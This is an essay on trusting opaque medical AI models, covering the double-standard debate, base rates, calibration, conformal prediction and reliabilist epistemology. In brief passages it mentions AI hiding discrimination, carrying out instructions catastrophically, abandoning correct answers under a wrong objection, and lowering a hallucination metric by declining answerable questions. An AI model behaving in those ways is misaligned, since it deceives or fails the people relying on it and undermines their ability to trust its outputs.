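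Some people overrule formulas well. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied judges who could depart from an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm. The economists found some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant facts the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events. This fits Meehl's example, since a broken leg is a relevant fact that the equation lacks, rather than just a feeling that this professor is different.

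Broken-leg cases are harder to recognise when nobody can read the formula. A parole officer can check whether Burgess's list already includes the fact that worries him. A doctor using ArteraAI Breast, the breast cancer program, knows which facts about the patient it uses, but not which features of the scanned slides affect the score. If she sees something alarming under the microscope and raises her estimate of the risk, she may be counting a feature the score already reflects. But if she learns that the laboratory scanned another patient's tissue by mistake, she can discard the score without knowing how the network works.

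### Language models and physicians

Language models are much more complicated than the formulas Meehl studied, and some now do far better than doctors on written cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises in which the doctor or the model had to ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. The doctors were right about 20% of the time on average, and Microsoft's most accurate system 85.5% of the time. However, the doctors were at a disadvantage because they worked without colleagues, textbooks or search engines. The journal also picks unusually hard cases.

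In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 model and two experienced doctors on the records of real patients at an emergency department in Boston. From the information available at triage, o1 gave the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, for about two-thirds of the patients, and the doctors did so for about half. The gap narrowed as more information became available. The doctors had only the text, so they could not use anything they would have noticed at the bedside. On the other hand, o1 dates from 2024, and much stronger models have appeared since.

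A language model can also write a rationale like the one for pneumonia, with findings, alternatives and a mechanism. This appears to meet Swartout's demand, but the written reasons may not match how the model reached its answer.

### The charge of a double standard

People's stated reasons don't always match how they reached their conclusions either. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None gave its position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked whether position had influenced them, nearly all said it had not. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by guessing at a plausible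 cause, much as an onlooker would.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, used evidence of this kind to argue that people expect too much of machines. They point out that anyone who has to judge whether a borrower will repay a loan, or whether a prisoner will reoffend, relies heavily on hunches and first impressions and may invent the reasons afterwards. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument in three steps:

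1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to object that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. Therefore, it is a mistake to object that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The charge of a double standard is based on the fact that society already lets people make important decisions despite their limited transparency. If that much transparency is enough for a judge or a doctor, the argument goes, it should be enough for a machine. Young (2022) reports for the British Psychological Society that Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and his colleagues think people may hold machines to a higher standard because they wrongly believe they understand how other people make decisions.

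Zerilli and colleagues' position is more moderate than Hill's summary suggests. They favour a legal right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision, but they think the explanation should resemble those people give each other, which are short and mention only the main reasons. They oppose the demand to see a system's inner workings. They criticise a 2018 report in which a committee of the British House of Lords said regulators should be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine, even if it was less accurate. No one requires doctors to describe the workings of their brains, and a patient could be worse off with a less accurate model.

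The claim that AI is at least as transparent as people may be true if transparency means knowing what caused a judgement, but it is doubtful if transparency means giving reasons that others can check. The doctor who diagnosed pneumonia may be wrong about what first made her think of it, but her colleague can still see the white patch she cited on the X-ray. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could not have given a good reason for their choice, because the stockings were identical.

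Looking for reasons after a first impression may also make the final diagnosis more accurate. Hanhart and Zohar report that general training in cognitive biases and reflective practice has not consistently improved doctors' diagnoses. "Deliberate reflection", however, has shown repeatable benefits. In this exercise, a doctor goes through the features of the case and works out which support her leading diagnosis and which count against it. She can do this without remembering how she thought of the diagnosis.

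Doctors and models can be held to the same standard, which is that someone else can check the reasons for their conclusions. Doctors can often give such reasons. If a pathologist could point to features of the breast cancer patient's tissue that are known to make the disease spread, those features would support the model's High label as well as they would support a doctor's opinion, whether or not the network had used them. At present, nobody can do this for the part of the score that comes from the slides. A doctor who says only that a patient "looks ill" also gives no reason that others can check, and she seldom has a measured record of accuracy to support her judgement. People who accept her judgement but reject the model's output do seem to be applying a double standard.

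Zerilli and colleagues are mainly concerned with justifying decisions, such as whether to grant bail or a loan, rather than beliefs. They say that explanations should be no more detailed than practical reasoning requires. A judge who gives sound legal reasons for a sentence has done much of what the law requires, but a doctor can give reasons that sound just as good and still be wrong about whether the patient has cancer. As Müller notes, people also demand far more justification from each other in court or in safety-critical work than in everyday life, so there is no single human standard for machines to match.

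### Replies to the charge

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2021) accept that people are opaque but still want a higher standard for machines. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, they use the example of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX that crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle, and the control software pushed the nose down. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing too steeply does not tell anyone what to fix. To learn that, investigators had to know that the design relied on a single sensor.

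Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that people should make any decision as transparent as they reasonably can. Algorithms should therefore meet a higher standard of transparency than human decisions, because engineers can examine and change an algorithm more easily than anyone can examine or change a brain. Engineers are also more responsible for what they design than for how other people think. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations can override, for instance if it would prevent the use of a powerful but opaque model that could bring a breakthrough.

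This is a good argument for examining whatever can be examined, but examining a black-box model is harder than the Boeing example suggests. An engineer chose to rely on one sensor, and another engineer could find that choice in the design. Nobody chose the individual settings of a deep network, and reading them would not reveal a comparable mistake. People can still examine how the developers chose the training cases and tested the model, and who labelled the cases. The default also doesn't settle what to do when the only accurate model available is one that nobody can explain.

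Hill argues that equal transparency does not justify treating AI systems and people equally. He thinks human opacity is safer because hidden thought processes are much the same from person to person and people have had a long time to get used to them, whereas AI systems come in many kinds, learn from very different data and change quickly. He mentions the fear that an AI might carry out its instructions in a bizarre and catastrophic way that no human decision-maker would choose, such as turning the universe into paper clips. A more ordinary worry is that AI will find new ways to discriminate and to hide it, while human prejudice remains predictable.

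Hill gives no measurements showing that human judgement is as uniform as he says, and experts often disagree about the same case. Hanhart and Zohar note that the diagnostic models they discuss learn from labels supplied by experts, so the labels reflect those disagreements. Hill's point about rapid change applies better to AI in general than to any one medical device. According to Hanhart and Zohar, these diagnostic models are fixed when regulators clear them, so the same model can build up a long record. The model will still be unfamiliar in a way that a doctor is not, because its record may not show how it will behave in an unusual case.

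Models can also repeat the same mistake on a much larger scale than doctors do. Suppose two radiologists each miss one tumour in ten. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miss only one tumour in a hundred. A second copy of a model that misses one in ten would miss the same tumours as the first. Human errors are not fully independent, since some tumours are hard for everyone to see, but a second doctor usually catches some of the tumours the first one misses.

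Hanhart and Zohar cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In an outside evaluation, it had an AUC of only 0.63 and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. This is a strong reason to be more careful with a widely used model than with one doctor. But the evaluators discovered the problem by comparing the model's outputs with what happened to patients, not by following its reasoning. Errors shared across hospitals are therefore at least as good an argument for more testing, especially on groups that were scarce in the training data, as for inspectable reasoning.

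A doctor can also question a colleague, which Hanhart and Zohar think matters even if the colleague can't fully explain their reasoning. A radiologist who is told that the patient had surgery on that lung last year may realise that the suspicious mark is a scar. A model that reads only images can't use this information, and overruling it corrects only that case unless someone has set up a way to report the error. This reply is weaker for language models, because a doctor can give them the new fact and ask them to reconsider. But they may abandon a correct answer when a doctor wrongly objects, as a junior colleague might.

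Hospitals and courts can hold a radiologist responsible for her mistakes, which gives her a reason to be careful. They can't hold a model responsible, although they may be able to hold the company that sells it or the doctor who relies on it responsible. But responsibility is weak evidence that any particular diagnosis is correct, because a careful radiologist who could lose her licence may still be wrong.

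When a model gives no reasons for its output, doctors can sometimes check the output against the evidence themselves. Hanhart and Zohar describe research by Sarah Lebovitz and her colleagues, who observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. The tools' outputs often differed from the radiologists' judgements. In one department, the radiologists worked through these differences by scrolling through neighbouring slices of a chest CT scan, changing the contrast and comparing earlier scans. In the other two, they tended to accept the output without scrutiny or ignore it. Radiologists looking at a single X-ray of a hand had far less to check the output against.

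It therefore matters whether a model works alone. Blackman and Veerapen reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend towards one. They object that many arguments for explainability assume that a doctor who uses a black-box model uses nothing else. They find the case against autonomous black-box models compelling, but not the case against all unexplainable tools. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and decides whether to refer the patient, without a physician reviewing the image. A primary care doctor who receives its decision has the photograph but, as Hanhart and Zohar point out, cannot check the decision against it. By contrast, an eye specialist who examines the patient can find the damaged blood vessels and show them to someone else.

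## What an average success rate says about one case

A primary care doctor who can't check a model's decision against the patient's photograph has to rely on the model's success rate with other people. How much she can infer about her own patient from that rate depends on how common the disease is among similar people, and on which people count as similar.

### The base rate

Suppose a model for detecting a disease has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%, so it wrongly flags 10% of healthy people. One hospital uses it to screen 10,000 members of the public, 1% of whom have the disease, and a specialist clinic uses it on 10,000 patients, 20% of whom have it.

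| | Public screening | Specialist clinic |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 2,000 |
| Correct positive results | 90 | 1,800 |
| False positive results | 990 | 800 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 8% | 69% |
| Share of negative results that are right | 99.9% | 97% |

The model is right about 90% of the people in both places. But a positive result is probably wrong at the screening programme and probably right at the clinic, because healthy people are so numerous at the screening programme that a tenth of them far outnumber the sick. If *p* is the share of people with the disease (the base rate), Bayes' theorem gives the probability that someone with a positive result has it:

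sensitivity × *p* / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

The calculation is simpler with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is 0.9/0.1, or 9. At the screening programme, the odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99, a probability of 1 in 12. At the clinic, they rise from 1:4 to 9:4. The result is equally strong evidence in both places, but the doctor has to know the starting odds. If her patient came for routine screening but mentions blurred vision, the right starting probability may be neither 1% nor 20%.

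### Groups hidden in the average

A model may also be more accurate for some patients than for others. Suppose it is right about 950 of 1,000 test cases. It could be right about 882 of 900 patients of one kind, which is 98%, and only 68 of the other 100. The overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by the size of the groups:

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 68% = 95%.

A patient in the smaller group may hear that the model is 95% accurate, even though it is wrong about nearly a third of patients in that group.

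The average does limit how bad her group's figure can be. Even if all 50 errors fell among those 100 patients, the model would be right about the other 50. In general, if the overall error rate is *e*, the error rate in a group making up a share *g* of the cases can't exceed *e*/*g*. For a group of 50 patients in this example, the limit is 100%, so the model could be wrong about all of them.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a program to detect people in driving images and found that its success rate varied with the conditions. It detected 65% of people overall (16,101 of 24,650) and the same share in clear daylight, but 58% in rain at night and only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Those 22 people are less than a thousandth of the total, so they barely affect the overall rate. With so few people, the rate for fog at dawn or dusk is uncertain, and a standard 95% interval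 runs from about 10% to 43%. The images contained only one truck in fog at night, which the program missed.

The researchers could look for these gaps because the images were labelled with weather and time of day. Nobody can check a group whose defining feature wasn't recorded. The number of possible groups also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a patient have more than a million combinations, and most will not occur in any test set.

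### The reference class problem

If risk and accuracy differ between groups, a patient needs to know which group's figure to use. In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn pointed out that everything has an indefinite number of properties and therefore belongs to an indefinite number of classes. An outcome's frequency can differ between those classes, and deciding which class to use is called the **reference class problem**.

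*On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. Suppose Karl has failed 10% of his other exams, and 40% of students fail this one. Both figures are relevant, but they can't both be his risk of failing. Combining them requires a theory of how a student's ability and an exam's difficulty interact, which the two percentages don't provide.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works when one class lies inside another. A doctor who knows the risk for women and for women over 70 should use the second figure for a 75-year-old woman. But Karl's exam attempts and all students' attempts at the statistics exam overlap only in the attempt he is about to make. Kotsoglou (2022), in *The Specific Evidence Rule*, a paper on statistical evidence in court, adds that a class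 with only one member has lost the generality that made it useful. The frequency of failure in a class containing only Karl's next attempt is either 0% or 100%, and nobody will know which until he gets his result.

It might help to treat a probability as someone's degree of belief about Karl, which philosophers call a credence, and not as a frequency in a class. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including this one. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection to a proposal to treat medical probabilities as credences. A doctor who reports her degree of belief still has to decide which objective considerations to base it on. (Philosophers who hold that reliable methods justify beliefs face a related difficulty, the generality problem, in saying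 which method produced a belief.)

The figure a predictive model gives for a patient depends on which facts about the patient its developers chose to include, and different choices can lead to very different figures. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern, 2010) describes a study by Stanley Lemeshow and colleagues of two formulas that predict whether intensive care patients will die. The formulas were about equally well calibrated and about equally good at separating patients who died from those who lived. Across 11,320 patients, their average predictions differed by only one percentage point, but for 19.8% of the patients, the two predictions differed by more than 20 points. Each formula used about a dozen risk factors, and they had only three in common.

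Stern uses six imaginary patients, three of whom will die, to show how this can happen. A method puts three patients in a high-risk group, where two die, and three in a low-risk group, where one dies. Nine different methods could do this, because the high-risk group can contain any two of the three who die and any one of the three who live. All nine have the same death rates in each group, yet no patient is in the same group under all of them. Lemeshow and colleagues concluded that hospitals could use such formulas to compare their performance or design trials, but not to decide on the care of individual patients.

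### Whether each patient has a true risk

Even if each patient has one true risk that the formulas estimate badly, outcomes can't fully determine it, as Imrey and Dawid (2015) point out in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. They define a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks. If 100 of 1,000 patients die, all 1,000 may have had a 10% risk, or 100 may have been certain to die and the other 900 certain to live. The number of deaths fits both possibilities because each patient lives or dies only once.

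Dawid asks what it would mean to know the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. An insurer could find people of the same age and sex who smoke, drink and exercise as much as Sam does, and work out what share died within a year. Adding more facts would change the figure. If it eventually settled, the insurer might call the result Sam's true risk. But Dawid sees little evidence that it would settle, and the insurer would run out of people who match Sam long before finding out. Full knowledge of a coin's motion might, in principle, show how it will land, which would make the probability of heads 0 or 1.

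Dawid concludes that objective individual risks do not exist. He thinks a risk is relative to the information someone takes into account. A doctor can therefore believe that a disease is determined by its causes and still give a patient a 9% risk, because she doesn't know all the causes.

If he is right, a doctor who gives the breast cancer patient the 8.7% figure for people with her High label isn't failing to report a more accurate figure that belongs to her alone. The patient can still complain if the doctor knows something relevant about her and ignores it.

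### Calibration

Even if there are no true risks, people can compare predicted probabilities with what happened. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the patients it gives a 70% risk have the outcome, and likewise for every other risk it gives.

A model can be calibrated without distinguishing high-risk patients from low-risk ones. About 3.5% of the patients in the ArteraAI validation study had distant spread recorded within five years. A program that gave every patient in the study a risk of 3.5% would be calibrated, but its AUC would be 0.5 and it would not help decide who should have chemotherapy.

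Dawid makes the same point about the weather. Suppose it rains every other day. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, and so is a forecaster with a crystal ball who gives 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one. They differ in their **Brier score**, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. Lower scores are better. The crystal ball scores 0, and the constant forecast scores 0.5², or 0.25. Looking only at alternate days also separates them, because it rains on all of these days or on none, while the constant forecast is still 50%.

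In Dawid's strictest test, the examiner can select days using any information the forecaster had, such as Tuesdays that followed two wet days. Dawid proved that if two forecasters use the same information and pass every such test, their forecasts must converge over time. Frequencies in groups of days therefore nearly determine what a forecaster should say about an individual day, given the information available.

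This result has limited use because a forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass the tests, so the tests can't determine the right figure for a particular day or patient. No method can guarantee forecasts that will pass whatever the weather turns out to be. Using more information makes the tests harder to pass, so Dawid thinks a forecaster might sensibly use only a few simple facts. The forecasts would then be less specific to the individual but easier to get right.

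### Multicalibration

In 2018, Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and other computer scientists introduced **multicalibration**, a version of this idea that works with limited data. It requires a model's average prediction to match the observed frequency, within a small tolerance, in every group on a long list. The groups can overlap, so nobody has to choose one reference class for a 75-year-old woman who smokes. Her prediction counts towards the averages for women, smokers and people over 70. The list can also include groups defined partly by the model's output, such as women with a predicted risk of about 20%.

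Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for everyone, but the actual rate is 10% among men and 30% among women. If there are equal numbers of each, the model is calibrated overall but wrong for both sexes. The procedure lowers the men's predictions by ten percentage points and raises the women's by ten, then corrects the predictions for smokers and the other groups. Correcting one group can introduce errors in another, so the procedure may have to correct some groups more than once.

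Correcting a model's predictions group by group is certain to finish. If a group makes up a share *g* of the population and its average prediction is off by *d*, correcting that average lowers the Brier score by *gd*², and the Brier score can't fall below zero. Suppose every group contains at least a tenth of the population and is corrected only when its average prediction is off by more than five percentage points. Each correction then lowers the score by at least 0.1 × 0.05², or 0.00025, so a model that starts at 0.25 needs at most 1,000 corrections. This assumes there is enough data to estimate each group's rate accurately.

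A similar argument applies to the two intensive care formulas, which differed by more than 20 points for about 2,240 patients. Splitting these patients by which formula gave the higher risk puts at least 1,120 in the larger group. The formulas' average predictions for that group are more than 20 points apart. But the group has only one death rate, so at least one formula must be off by more than 10 points in its average prediction. With over a thousand patients, a hospital could see which formula was wrong and correct it. Aaron Roth, Alexander Tolbert and Scott Weinstein published a procedure in 2023 that repeats this step until two models seldom disagree by much.

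Stern is therefore right that two models with equally good overall records can give one patient very different risks, but enough data can reduce the conflict. Two other problems are harder to remove. Models may agree because they lack the same important fact. A patient with an unusual combination of illnesses may also belong only to large groups whose other members are not much like her. Multicalibration ensures that the predictions are right on average for those groups, but they may still be wrong for her.

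### Conformal prediction

**Conformal prediction** puts a range around each output of any model, including a black box, without changing the model. The ranges are wide enough to contain the true value in a chosen share of cases. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a common version called split conformal prediction. Suppose a model predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, and a doctor wants ranges that contain the true value 80% of the time.

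1. The developers train the model on one set of patients.
2. They apply it to patients it was not trained on, here nine of them, and record how far each prediction was from the actual fall in blood pressure. Suppose the errors, from smallest to largest, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 and 15 mmHg.
3. They multiply 80% by the number of patients plus one, which gives 0.8 × 10 = 8, and take the eighth smallest error, 9 mmHg. (If the result is not a whole number, they round it up.)
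4. For a new patient, the doctor adds 9 to the model's prediction and subtracts 9 from it. If the model predicts a fall of 12 mmHg, the range is 3 to 21.

The method assumes that the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine. If so, and if there are no ties, her error is equally likely to take any of the ten places when all ten errors are ranked by size. The range contains her true value if her error is among the eight smallest, which has a probability of 8 in 10. This probability doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is, although a bad model will have wide ranges.

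A finite 95% range requires at least 19 patients. With only nine, the third step gives 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there is no tenth error, so the range would have to be infinite. The guarantee fails if later patients differ from those in the test (distribution shift).

### An average guarantee and a guarantee for each patient

The 80% in this example is an average over all patients, which statisticians call **marginal coverage**. Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's 95% ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for older patients to keep the average at 95%. A 22-year-old patient would prefer **conditional coverage**, where the range is right 95% of the time for people with exactly her characteristics.

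Statisticians have proved that, without making assumptions about the data, no useful method can guarantee every patient a range with a 95% chance of containing her true value. Age, weight and blood pressure vary continuously, so no earlier patient will match a new patient exactly. People who nearly match her are evidence about her only if similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, which is an assumption. Without it, her true value could be anywhere, so a method that guarantees 95% coverage for every such patient must produce ranges whose expected length is infinite. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes similar impossibility results for estimating the average outcome of people with given characteristics. When the outcome is whether a patient dies, that average is her risk of death.

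Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, such as 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. One crude way to get it is to use ranges with 99.5% coverage overall. If the ranges are wrong for only 0.5% of all patients, they can't be wrong for more than 0.5%/0.1, or 5%, of any group that large, by the same arithmetic that limits the errors in a hidden subgroup.

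Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better than this. Suppose a method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group with a share of at least δ, whatever the distribution of the data. If patients' characteristics vary continuously, the average length of its ranges must be at least the smallest value, for *c* between 0 and 1, of

(1 − α)/(1 − *c*α) × *L*(1 − *c*αδ).

Here *L*(*t*) is the shortest average length that gives overall coverage *t* when the distribution is known. When *c* is 1, the expression is the length of the ranges in the crude method. Smaller values of *c* account for methods that occasionally return an empty range at random.

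For large groups, the extra width may be acceptable. If the model's errors follow a normal distribution with the same spread for everyone, 99.5% ranges are about 43% wider than 95% ranges. Protecting every group as small as one patient in a thousand would require overall coverage of 99.995%. The ranges would then be about twice as wide as the 95% ranges, and the developers would need at least 19,999 patients to calculate them. If large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the ranges would be wider still.

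If the developers choose the groups in advance, they can apply the method separately to, say, men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, and guarantee 95% coverage in each group. But each group needs at least 19 patients, and ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 groups. The 22-year-old patient also gets a guarantee only for her group, not for her in particular.

A model's ranges could still be good for every actual patient. The theorem shows only that a guarantee for each kind of patient requires either very wide ranges or an assumption about which patients are alike. Engineers make such assumptions too, but they can often support them. Mechanics, for example, gives them good reason to expect a beam 10.1 metres long to behave much like one of 10 metres. It is much harder to say which tissue slides count as similar for a black-box model of breast cancer, because nobody knows which features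 of the slides matter.

### What a model's own confidence adds

Many models give a probability with each answer, and a user can learn more about a case from it than from the overall success rate. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 cases correctly. It gives a high probability for 700 of its answers, of which 693 are right, and a lower one for the other 300, of which 207 are right. A doctor can then expect high-probability answers to be right 99% of the time and lower-probability answers 69% of the time.

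The probability is useful here only because someone has compared it with the outcomes of many cases. It would not be useful in this way if the model gave 99% with every answer. The doctor is also still relying on a reference class, the cases in which the model was this confident. Seven of the 700 high-confidence answers were wrong, and she can't tell from the probability whether the answer for her patient is one of them.

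Language models can express doubt by declining to answer, and they vary widely in how often they do so. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks them difficult factual questions and calculates a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model got wrong or declined to answer. In September 2026, the firm reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

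A difference of this size matters to someone who has just received an answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. One has a hallucination rate of 92%, so it also gives about 37 wrong answers, and 62% of the answers it gives are right. The other has a rate of 51%, so it gives about 20 wrong answers, and 75% of the answers it gives are right. An answer from the second model deserves more trust, even though both have the same accuracy on the 100 questions.

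A low hallucination rate is not enough, because a model could achieve it by declining questions it would have answered correctly. Artificial Analysis notes that GPT-6 Astra lowered its rate without losing accuracy, unlike some other models. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its overall index of AI models in October, it gave accuracy on these questions twice as much weight as avoiding wrong answers. The hallucination rate is also an average over the test's questions, so a model that declines appropriately on history questions may still guess about a rare cancer. A doctor would need separate figures for medical questions to find out.

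Confidence figures are least dependable for unusual cases, where doctors often need them most. A program trained to sort photographs of retinas into healthy and diseased must divide its probability between those two labels. If a nurse uploads a picture of something else by mistake, the program may still give a high probability of disease, and its past accuracy on retinas is no reason to believe it.

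## Whether reliability alone justifies belief

Suppose the nurse uploads a proper photograph of the retina and the program reports disease. The program has usually been right about such photographs, but the doctor can't see why it gave this answer. Whether the doctor is justified in believing the answer depends on what justification requires, which philosophers were debating well before deep learning.

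**Internalists** hold that people are justified in a belief only if they have access to whatever justifies it, such as evidence they could cite if they thought about it. **Externalists** hold that facts the believer knows nothing about can justify a belief. A small child who sees a dog in the garden can't say how well her eyes work. An externalist can say her belief is justified because eyesight usually produces true beliefs. An internalist has to find the justification in something available to her, such as what she seems to see.

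### Process reliabilism

The best-known externalist theory comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman observed that people regard beliefs as unjustified when they come from wishful thinking, guesswork or hasty generalisation, which often produce false beliefs. People regard beliefs as justified when they come from eyesight, memory or good reasoning, which mostly produce true ones. Under his **process reliabilism**, a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it. The process can sometimes be wrong but must be right well over half the time, though Goldman left the exact share vague.

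Whether a belief is justified depends partly on what caused it. A doctor may have a normal test result but believe that her patient is healthy only because she likes him. Her belief is unjustified, even though she has good evidence for it. A belief reached by reasoning is also justified only if the beliefs it is based on are justified. If a doctor concludes from a model's output that her patient has a disease, her belief is justified only if she read the output correctly, the model is reliable, and her reasoning is sound.

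A process can have a good record without being reliable. A model that guesses at random might get twenty cases in a row right by luck, but it would still do no better than chance on the next one. A good record is evidence of reliability, and it is stronger evidence when it is longer and covers more varied cases.

### The clairvoyant and the hidden thermometer

In 1980, Laurence BonJour objected to theories like Goldman's with the case of Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence for or against clairvoyance in general or his own power. One day Norman finds himself believing, without having any vision of the President, that the President is in New York City. A reliable process produced the belief, so process reliabilism seems to imply that it is justified. BonJour thought it plainly wasn't, because as far as Norman can tell, it is no better than a hunch.

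Keith Lehrer told a similar story in *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon secretly implants a tiny device in Mr Truetemp's head. The device senses the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it, which he accepts without ever checking them or wondering where they come from. When he thinks that it is 104 degrees, he is right, but Lehrer denied that he knows it. Truetemp is closer than Norman to someone who uses a black-box model, because his beliefs come from a machine built to be accurate.

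In one reliabilist reply, Goldman suggested that people keep mental lists of processes they have found reliable or unreliable, and judge beliefs by those lists. Clairvoyance resembles processes on most people's list of unreliable ones, so Norman's belief strikes them as unjustified even though he is guaranteed to be right in the story. This may explain the reaction, but it doesn't show whether the reaction is correct. A new kind of model wouldn't be on anybody's list until someone had tested it.

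Jack Lyons adds that beliefs that don't come from reasoning are justified only if they come from a system that developed through both learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. Norman's power presumably didn't develop that way. Goldman also suggested that Norman's belief might start out justified but lose its justification because of what philosophers call a defeater. For example, if Alice sees a red vase and a friend then tells her that it is a white vase under a red light, she should stop believing that it is red, even if the friend is mistaken. Similarly, a doctor should stop relying on a model's output if a technician tells her that the images came from a type of scanner that nobody has tested with the model.

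### The clinician who has read the validation study

A doctor who has read a model's validation study is in a better position than Norman or Truetemp, because she knows that the output came from a model, roughly what the model does, and how often it was right about patients whose outcomes were known. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) points out that an internalist can also accept this as justification. An accurate model's output is evidence that what it predicts is true, so if she has no evidence against the prediction, believing it seems to fit her evidence.

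The clairvoyance objection therefore has little force against her, although it does apply to someone who accepts a model's outputs with no idea how accurate the model is. Most users fall between the two. A busy doctor may not have read the study but may know that a regulator cleared the model and that the hospital tested it. These are also reasons to believe the model's outputs, as long as the regulator and the hospital did their work properly.

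A doctor can't justify trusting a model just by using it many times. The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver called Roxanne who believes whatever her fuel gauge reads. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again. After many such readings, she decides that the gauge is accurate. But she compares the gauge only with her own belief, which came from the gauge, so she could never have found an error. A hospital would make the same mistake if it recorded a model's diagnoses as correct whenever nobody challenged them. Testing the model on held-out cases avoids this mistake if the correct diagnoses were established independently of the model.

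Suppose the model is unreliable, but the developers faked the validation study so well that no reader could tell. The doctor would have the same reasons as before to trust the model, yet process reliabilism implies that her belief is unjustified, which seems harsh. Philosophers have raised the same objection with a story about a demon who gives people false experiences exactly like real ones. Some reliabilists reply that the victims' beliefs are blameless but unjustified. In medicine, it helps to judge the doctor's conduct by her reasons and patients' safety by the model's actual reliability.

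Internalists can still object that the doctor's reasons are all about the model, not about what is happening in her patient's body. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* compares some beliefs based on models with beliefs based on bare statistical evidence, which gives only the frequency of a trait in a group. Many philosophers think such evidence can't provide knowledge. The paper's example is an algorithm that detected Covid from a feature unrelated to the disease, so its success depended on how the patient happened to be positioned.

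### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek applied Goldman's theory to computer simulations and called the result **computational reliabilism**. If someone's belief results from a reliable computational process, the belief is justified, even if nobody can follow the process. They listed four sources of evidence that a process is reliable:

- verification and validation, which compare a program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
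- robustness analysis, which examines whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification
- a history of successful and unsuccessful uses of similar methods
- the judgement of experts

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extended the theory to medicine. For example, they argue that medical staff are justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose calculated by a program if the program is reliable. They doubt that explanations could justify this trust instead. Suppose a second program shows which features of a mole led the first to classify it as a melanoma. The doctor then needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque as the first.

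This regress is a good objection to explanations that come from another black box, but it doesn't apply to a model simple enough to read, such as Burgess's list of 21 facts about prisoners. A similar regress also threatens reliabilism, because a doctor needs a reason to trust the validation study. She can stop asking for reasons at some point, as everybody must, but so can someone who relies on an explanation. Durán and Jongsma's position on transparency is unclear. They say that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

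Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, sets out the two views as rival definitions. In slightly simpler words, they are:

1. **Transparency.** A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output just in case someone has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm arrived at it, and the person has reasons to believe that this account is correct.
2. **Computational reliabilism.** A person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and to achieve this, people must have specified, coded and maintained it using a variety of **reliability indicators**.

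The breast cancer patient's doctor doesn't meet the first definition, because nobody can show how the program got from the slide to the score. The doctor may meet the second, but that definition needs adjusting for programs that give risks, because a single patient's outcome can't make a risk of 8.7% true or false. Calibration is the obvious replacement for truth.

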